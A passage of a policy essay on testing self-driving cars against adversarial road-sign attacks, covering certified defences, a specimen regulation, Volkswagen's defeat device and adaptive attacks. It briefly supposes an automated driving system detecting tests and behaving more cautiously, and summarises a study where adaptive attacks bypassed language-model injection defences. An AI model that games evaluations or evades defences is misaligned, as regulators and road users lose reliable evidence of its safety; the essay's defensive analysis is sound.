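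Hamon and Junklewitz knew both AI and security, but they couldn't develop a reliable way to make working stickers in the time they had. They concluded that such attacks on real roads would take substantial resources and knowledge, which would lower the threat rating for the time being. That was a reasonable conclusion to draw from one attack in 2023. Two years later, Ma and colleagues' false signs fooled two production cars almost every time, so an authority would have been wrong to exclude sign attacks because of the earlier difficulty.

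The study is a stronger warning to test laboratories. If a laboratory followed a published description but printed the stickers slightly wrong and placed them a few degrees off, it might find that every car resisted them. The laboratory would need a check like FIDO's, such as showing that each sticker fools a known, undefended classifier under the test conditions.

### A guarantee against every small change

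Tests cover only the attacks that somebody tries, but a mathematical guarantee can cover every attack within a stated limit, including ones nobody has invented yet. Such a guarantee wouldn't go out of date as a list of test attacks does.

The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, most of the noisy copies it could produce are ones the clean picture could also have produced, so the proportions of the answers can change only by a limited amount.

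Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ the probability of the next most common. No attack can change the final answer if the size of the change to the picture is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 2.33 for a probability of 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. Suppose the noise is 0.25, and the classifier reads 99% of the noisy copies as a stop sign and 1% as a speed limit. Then

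$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}\,(2.33 + 2.33) \approx 0.58.$$

The guaranteed minimum share for "stop sign" falls as the attacker's change grows. It is about 91% at a change of 0.25 and 50% at 0.58, where "speed limit" could have an equal share.

The guarantee depends on $p_A$, which the software can only estimate from a sample. To show with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99, the software needs 688 noisy copies that all give the same answer. A tester can do this slowly in a laboratory, but the guarantee applies to the car only if it also classifies several noisy copies of every frame while driving. The guarantee is also only that the answer won't change, so if the classifier misreads the clean sign, the guarantee applies to the wrong answer.

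### Why a limit on pixel changes does not describe a sticker

The radius of 0.58 is a distance between two pictures. Each pixel has three colour values, from 0 for dark to 1 for bright. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in these values. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, which is about three times the radius.

A picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.58 evenly over them, each value moves by about 0.005, or 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture, which is too little for anyone to see. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes across the whole picture, which an attacker could make only with access to the car's data.

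A sticker does the opposite, changing a small area a great deal. If it covers 5% of the same picture and alters each colour value there by 0.5, the distance is

$$\sqrt{205 \times 3 \times 0.5^2} \approx 12.4,$$

about 21 times the guaranteed radius. To cover it with the same class probabilities, the noise would have to be 5.3, more than five times the full range from dark to bright. No sign would be readable through that.

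The distance between the original and altered images also depends on where the car is. When the sign is far enough away to fill only 16 by 16 pixels, the same sticker covers about 13 pixels, and the distance between the images falls to 3.1. A regulator who limited pixel changes would therefore allow or forbid the same sticker depending on how far away the camera was. A person with a sticker has no use for such a limit, and a tester at the roadside cannot measure whether a sticker meets it.

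### Guarantees against a patch

A limit on area describes a sticker much better. The attacker may print anything on a patch that covers no more than a stated share of the picture. On a sign 75 centimetres across that fills the picture, a 2% patch could be a square about 10.6 centimetres on each side. A tester can check the size with a ruler, and the share stays the same at any distance if the software always crops the picture to the sign.

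*PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), gives a guarantee of this kind by covering parts of the picture. The software moves a blank mask over the picture so that at least one position hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For each position that gives an unusual answer, the software keeps the first mask in place and moves a second one over the picture. If the first mask hides the patch, the answer stays the same wherever the second mask goes. If the patch is still visible and causes a wrong answer, one position of the second mask will hide it and change the answer. The software can therefore identify which answer to trust.

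The proof requires the classifier to read the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, and 36 mask positions give 630 pairs to check. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly. For 62.1% of all pictures, it could guarantee a correct answer despite any single square patch covering 2% of the picture. The other pictures had no guarantee, but an attack on them might still fail. These results are from 2022 and based on everyday photographs, so they don't show what a current sign recogniser could achieve.

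A partly covered stop sign may be easier for a classifier to recognise than a partly covered everyday photograph, because the sign has a distinctive shape, colour and word. Speed limit signs can be harder. If a mask hides the first digit of an 80 km/h sign, no classifier could tell it from a 30 km/h sign, so none could meet the condition. A regulator would have to set the patch size separately for such signs or accept that some can't have a guarantee.

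A guarantee for one patch also doesn't cover several stickers spread over a sign, as in Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, or a false sign on a billboard, where the attacker controls the whole picture. It applies only to the classifier's output for one image, while the car's behaviour also depends on the detector, the tracker and the brakes. A proof can therefore strengthen a manufacturer's evidence about one component, but an authority would still need to drive the car past altered signs.

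### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

In October 2026 the Netherlands presented an approach without such tests to the UN group on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, each manufacturer would run an AI management system in addition to its management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The AI management system would cover training data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in use. The proposal is meant to avoid test procedures for the AI in particular products and a new approval each time a manufacturer updates a model.

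The proposal follows ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for organisations that manage AI. NEN (2026), the Dutch standards body, published the European edition in March. The proposal also resembles how RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, already approves vehicle cybersecurity, first assessing the manufacturer's management system and then the vehicle type. RDW's *Software updates* describes a similar arrangement for software updates, which also includes specific requirements for the vehicle type. For AI, the Dutch proposal would add the company audit but no equivalent test of the product.

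The strongest argument for relying on a management system is that manufacturers update their models often. Suppose an attack test took 2,100 approaches, as many as FIDO's attempts, at two minutes each, or 70 hours of track time. A manufacturer that updated its model every month would need 840 hours a year for each vehicle type, and a fix for a newly published sticker attack would have to wait for track time. A management system also works for any kind of model, including end-to-end systems, for which nobody has yet agreed on tests.

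An audit can find problems that a test of one car would miss. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 the UK asked the same UN group to add six organisational risks to its list. One is that the people who check a model may not be independent of those who developed it. Another is that safety procedures may deteriorate over time. A car could pass every test in the year it was approved while the company that updates it was letting its checks lapse.

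But an audit of procedures leaves the manufacturer to decide how robust its system must be. Good procedure also doesn't guarantee a good result. In the German trial, the classifier with properly separated data failed under attack. Chen and colleagues' stop-sign tests showed that training against one attack may give little protection against another. A manufacturer could therefore follow its procedures and still release an update that protects its cars against one sticker but not a different one, and without a measured result, no one outside the company would know.

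FIDO compromises between testing everything independently and trusting the manufacturer. In its smaller certification tests, the laboratory tests only 25 people. If it finds no false accepts in 300 comparisons, it can show only that the false accept rate is probably below about 0.5%. The manufacturer must therefore support a claim of 0.01% or better with its own data from at least 245 people, and the laboratory checks that its own results are consistent with the claim. A vehicle authority could let manufacturers test their own updates on similar terms, but the check would catch only gross errors. In FIDO's test, the laboratory would see no false accepts 74% of the time even if the true rate were 0.1%, ten times the claim.

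For attack robustness, the case for measured results is stronger than the case for a management system alone. The cost of retesting is a good reason to make the update test smaller than the approval test, but not to omit both. The Dutch proposal is more persuasive as an addition to testing, because someone has to make sure that the manufacturer runs its tests between approvals.

The UN group has not chosen between them. It is writing a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems, due to go to the UN vehicle forum as a formal document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafts list lack of robustness, corrupted training data and insufficient test coverage among the risks, and UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* pairs its risks with "illustrative" management practices, not requirements. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that when the UK and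 Germany proposed the group in March 2025, the EU's representative insisted that its results should not prejudge the need for further steps such as regulatory requirements.

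## An attack-robustness requirement written out

None of the vehicle rules described so far states how often a car may fail when somebody alters a road sign. The example below shows what such a rule would have to contain. No authority has proposed it, and a regulator could reasonably choose other figures.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| ODD | The rule applies to any ADS whose ODD includes junctions with stop signs. Tests take place by day and night, in dry weather and rain, at 30, 40 and 50 km/h, as far as the ODD includes these conditions. |
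| Attacker | Two people with public information about the car, the use of one such car for 20 working days, €5,000 for materials and computing, and five minutes alone with a sign. They have no access to the software or the manufacturer's data. |
| Classes of attack | A: stickers covering up to 20% of a real stop sign. B: a printed sheet over the whole face of a real stop sign. C: a picture elsewhere that software may take for a stop sign. People must still recognise the signs in A and B, and must not take the picture in C for a stop sign. |
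| Behaviour scored | In A and B, the car must stop before the line. In C, it must not stop or brake harder than 3 m/s². |
| Threshold | In each class, the car must fail in fewer than 1% of approaches, with 95% confidence. |
| Trials | 299 approaches in each class without a failure, each to a different design that a laboratory draws at random from a published method. |
| After a failure | The authority refuses approval for roads with stop signs until the manufacturer has fixed the cause and the car has passed a new test in all three classes. If a failure comes to light after approval, the manufacturer must report it within 72 hours and keep its cars off such roads until it has a remedy. |

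The requirement allows the attacker to use a car because anyone can buy, hire or hail one. The laboratory counts stops because it can do so with any system. The car's map must not show the test sign, or the result would depend on the map. The laboratory must also clear the car's memory of signs between approaches, as Ma and colleagues did on two production cars by driving away from the site after every run.

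### Why 299 approaches

If a car fails in exactly 1% of approaches, its chance of completing $n$ approaches without a failure is $0.99^n$. That chance first drops below 5% at 299 approaches, using the same zero-failure calculation as for deaths per hour. At 299 approaches per class, testing all three classes takes 897 approaches, or about 30 hours of track time at two minutes each.

Ma's team made ten runs for each case. That was enough to show that an attack works, but ten approaches without a failure would show only that a car fails less than 26% of the time.

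The 1% limit is a compromise. It still allows up to ten cars in 1,000 to drive through an altered sign, but testing against a 0.1% limit would take 2,995 approaches per class and about 300 hours in all.

A zero-failure test is also hard on good cars. A car that fails in only 0.1% of approaches, ten times better than the limit, would fail the whole test more often than it passed. Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer but longer, because the laboratory needs more approaches to reach the same confidence:

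| Failures allowed per class | Approaches per class | Chance that a car with a 0.1% failure rate passes one class | Chance that it passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 77% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 92% |

The authority has to choose a row before the test begins. If it let a manufacturer continue to 473 approaches after one failure in the first 299, the chance of a car with a 1% failure rate passing a class would rise from 5% to nearly 8%.

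### Why each approach needs a new design

A sticker that fools a car once will probably fool it again, so repeated approaches to one sign provide much less evidence than approaches to different signs. Suppose the laboratory used 20 designs and approached each 15 times, for 300 approaches in total. If one design in ten always fooled the car and the others never did, the car's true failure rate would be 10%. There is a 12% chance that the 20 designs would include none of the bad ones, and the car would then pass.

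Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials. With $n$ approaches in total and $m$ for each design, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the results for one design are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For the example above, $\rho$ is 1 and the 300 approaches count as 20. If $\rho$ were 0.5, they would count as about 38. Even 299 different designs aren't fully independent if one computer program made them all, or if the laboratory tested them all on one sunny afternoon.

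The result also applies only to the kind of designs the laboratory sampled. Suppose one in 1,000 designs that its method can produce defeats the car. The car then has a 74% chance of passing the class, but an attacker who can try designs on a computer with similar software may find a working one after about 1,000 attempts.

### Training for a published test

Manufacturers can tune their cars to a published method of generating stickers, as they can to any published test. A dishonest manufacturer could even make the car detect the test.

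Volkswagen did this with diesel emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves cars' emissions before sale, using five standard laboratory cycles. The main one prescribes the car's speed on rollers for all of its 1,874 seconds. Volkswagen's software used speed, steering-wheel position and air pressure, among other things, to detect when a car was on the rollers (Daly and Krisher, 2015, *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*). It then switched on the full pollution controls. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen put the software in 11 million cars worldwide, starting with the 2009 model year. The scheme was exposed only after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the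 road.

An ADS would have even more clues that it was being tested, such as its satellite position and repeated approaches to the same junction, and it could drive more cautiously during the test. The gap between test and road performance can also grow without fraud. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) reported that road emissions had moved further from laboratory results as manufacturers optimised their cars for the standard test cycles.

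The authority needs some sticker designs that manufacturers haven't seen, because a published method of generating stickers will always cover less than a resourceful attacker could think of. Training for the test would do no harm if the test covered everything the stated attacker could do, since the manufacturer would then have done what the regulator wanted.

The EPA took this approach with emissions. A week after it accused Volkswagen, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions reasonably expected in normal use. It would not disclose the tests. *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal* (Cook, 2015) quoted an official as saying, "They don't need to know." The extra tests helped the agency find undisclosed software in Fiat Chrysler's diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. The auditors suggested publishing the general parameters of the tests but not the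 methods.

For stop signs, an authority could publish the classes of attack, the attacker's budget and the scoring, but withhold the method behind some of the designs. It wouldn't need many undisclosed designs, because a car that fails on 10% of them has only a 4% chance of passing a test with 30 of them. The EPA's legal power would be a poor model for the wording, however, because the rule, as reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), covers conditions "reasonably expected" in "normal operation and use", and a manufacturer could argue that sabotage is not normal operation.

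### Attackers who adapt to the car

Keeping the attack designs secret prevents training for the test, but the attacks may still be weak and make the car look more robust than it is. Researchers have repeatedly relied on weak attacks to test machine-learning defences. They now distinguish a fixed attack from an adaptive one, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as an attack constructed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works.

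*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that a defender who can see the attacker's method before choosing a defense has a large advantage, because they can train a new model against it. A fixed list of test attacks gives the manufacturer this advantage. On the road the order is reversed, because the car is on sale for years and attackers can study it before choosing a method.

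A defence that stops nearly every attack on a fixed list may still fail against attacks adapted to it. The clearest recent evidence comes from language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against text designed to manipulate such models. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of them had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of those that a search program had tailored to them. These percentages don't carry over to cars, because an attacker can try thousands of messages on a language model in the time it takes to drive past one sign.

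Because a regulator can never show that the best possible attack fails, the specimen needs a further clause that tests the best attacks a team can develop within a given budget. Once the software is final, an independent team with the stated attacker's time and money develops attacks on the car and submits its five best designs in each class. The car must then handle 20 approaches to each design without a failure.

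Repeated approaches make sense here because the test is now about one design at a time. If the car handles all twenty approaches to a design, that shows the design works less than 14% of the time. This bound is much weaker than the 1% limit, but it applies to the designs most likely to defeat the car. Testing all 15 designs takes 300 approaches, or 10 hours. The car fails if any design defeats it.

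This result depends on the team's skill. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that an adaptive attack was probably badly made if it does hardly any better than one that ignores the defence. If the team's designs did no better than random ones, the authority couldn't tell whether the car was robust or the team was unskilled, unless the team had first beaten a system with a known weakness, as in FIDO's check on its fakes.

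### Updates after the test

A software update can void the test result. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) showed that some attacks that had failed against an old image classifier succeeded against the new one, even when the new one was more robust on average.

For example, suppose the old version resists attacks on 900 of 1,000 pictures and the new one resists attacks on 940. The new version may resist attacks on 70 pictures where the old one failed, but fail on 30 where the old one succeeded. If those 30 are all stop signs, the update has made the car more dangerous at junctions even though its overall score has improved. Angioni's team developed a training method that reduces such losses but doesn't eliminate them.

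Replaying old attacks isn't enough to find the losses, because the new model may have a weakness that those attacks don't exploit. Angioni and colleagues therefore designed new attacks against each version. Testing each update in full would take 30 hours for the random designs alone, or 360 hours a year for a manufacturer that updates monthly.

A smaller test could still catch a serious loss of robustness. If the laboratory tests 59 new designs per class and sees no failures, it can show that the failure rate is below 5%. Testing all three classes this way takes about six hours. The manufacturer could run many more designs in simulation beforehand. Shen and colleagues compared a simulator with 20 real drives towards an altered stop sign and found an average correlation of 0.75 between the simulated and real detection results. That is high enough to screen an update for obvious problems but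 too low to prove a failure rate of 1%, and it was measured for only one type of attack.

Urgent fixes need an exception. If somebody publishes a sticker attack that works, the manufacturer should be able to release a fix at once and have it tested within, say, 30 days.

### Signs that would fool people too

UN rules compare an ADS with a competent and careful human driver, but people also make mistakes when somebody tries to deceive them. Gilmer and colleagues mention camouflage, disguises, smoke and mirrors. They also point out that stop signs go missing or fall over, and that cars have to cope with this anyway. If a vandal can remove a stop sign, and a careful driver would then drive through the junction, it may seem unreasonable to demand more of a machine.

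However, a missing sign endangers every driver, so somebody is likely to notice and report it. A sign that fools only software can stay up for weeks because, as *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023) observes, human drivers would pay little attention to a few graffiti marks.

Ma and colleagues measured how far people and software differ. They made attack images that left out one feature of a stop sign at a time, then tested them on software and on 100 people:

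| Feature left out | People who saw a stop sign | Images in which software saw one |
|---|---|---|
| Octagonal shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| The word "STOP" | 19% | 82% |
| All of these and the pattern | 16% | 54% |

People relied most on the word on the sign, which mattered least to the software. Comparing the car with a human driver therefore sets a clear standard for some attacks but not for others. If the word is legible and the sign is otherwise normal, a careful driver will nearly always stop, so the car should too. If paint covers the whole sign, people may miss it as well, so the car's failure is little evidence of how well it resists deception.

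The specimen deals with this by using people to decide which signs belong in the test, not to set the pass mark, but its wording needs to be more exact. In another of Ma's studies, only 90% of 121 people said that a picture of an ordinary stop sign contained a real one. A rule requiring 95% of people to recognise an altered sign would have excluded even the unaltered one. The rule should instead admit an altered sign if its recognition rate is, for example, no more than five percentage points below that of the unaltered sign. A panel of 121 is rather small for this, because it can measure a rate of 90% only to within about five points.

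The requirement also needs a limit for false signs. In the same study, 21% of people thought that Ma's attack image contained a real stop sign. A manufacturer could fairly object to a test in which a fifth of human drivers might also brake. But people studying a picture on a screen aren't driving, so a better panel would watch video shot from the driver's seat, for as long as a driver would see the sign.

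The 1% limit is a decision about how much risk to accept. It can't be presented as the human level, because none of these studies measured how often careful drivers stop at altered signs.

### What the remedies cost

Regulators already use something close to most of these remedies, though usually for other dangers:

| Remedy | Closest existing use | Cost in the specimen or in practice |
|---|---|---|
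| Undisclosed test items | EPA emissions tests since 2015 | Slower approvals, more work for staff |
| Independent attack team | Penetration testing of biometric devices | 40 working days of skilled labour and 10 hours on the track |
| Retesting after updates | EPA rules on testing used cars | About 6 hours on the track per update |
| Safe response when sensors disagree | UN rules on fallback to a safe state | Needless stops |
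| Duty to report and fix | Recalls and UN monitoring rules | Staff to analyse the reports |

Undisclosed items are the least burdensome addition, because the laboratory has to make designs anyway, but they can still add time and work. The EPA warned manufacturers that its extra tests could lengthen approval and put more miles on the test cars. Its auditors found that staff numbers had stayed flat since 2012 while applications and the number of cars in use had grown, and that the new tests added to the strain on staff.

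An attack team costs more and needs skills that few vehicle authorities have. Nasr and colleagues found human attackers highly effective but expensive to use at scale. Their own contest had more than 500 participants, so a team of two working for 20 days is modest by comparison. Shen and colleagues put the price of a research vehicle at about $250,000, which would be a bigger obstacle for a university than for an authority, since an authority can require the manufacturer to supply a car. If a regulator could afford only one addition to the random test, the team would probably be the best choice, because only the team looks for the attack that a real attacker would choose.

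The EPA shares the cost of retesting with manufacturers. Since 2004, it has required them to test privately owned cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles and report the results, while the agency tests some cars itself. A vehicle authority could likewise let manufacturers run the six-hour update test and repeat a sample of those tests itself.

A required safe response can protect the car even from an attack that nobody has tested. If the map shows a stop sign but the camera doesn't detect one, the car can stop as if the sign were there. Suppose a car passes 50 junctions a day, and at one in 1,000 the map shows a stop sign that isn't there. The car then makes one needless stop every 20 days, and a fleet of 4,000 makes 200 a day. At a junction, a needless stop is mostly a nuisance, since drivers behind expect cars to stop there. On a motorway, the safe response to an unexpected stop sign is usually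 to keep driving, so the rule would have to specify the response for each type of road.

Duties to report and fix depend on good analysis of the reports. Roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the West Virginia study alerted the EPA, but the agency's auditors say that someone noticed the pattern only when looking back at the data. An authority that received thousands of reports of missed stop signs could just as easily overlook the few involving signs with the same sticker, so it would need the camera images as well as the counts.

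Road authorities could also change the signs. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) altered the standard designs to make them harder to attack and tested the new signs on 118 people. Participants identified 93% of the signs designed to resist physical attacks, so these were about as easy to recognise as existing signs. Redesigned signs would help every manufacturer at once, but somebody would have to pay for them, and cars would still encounter the old ones for years.
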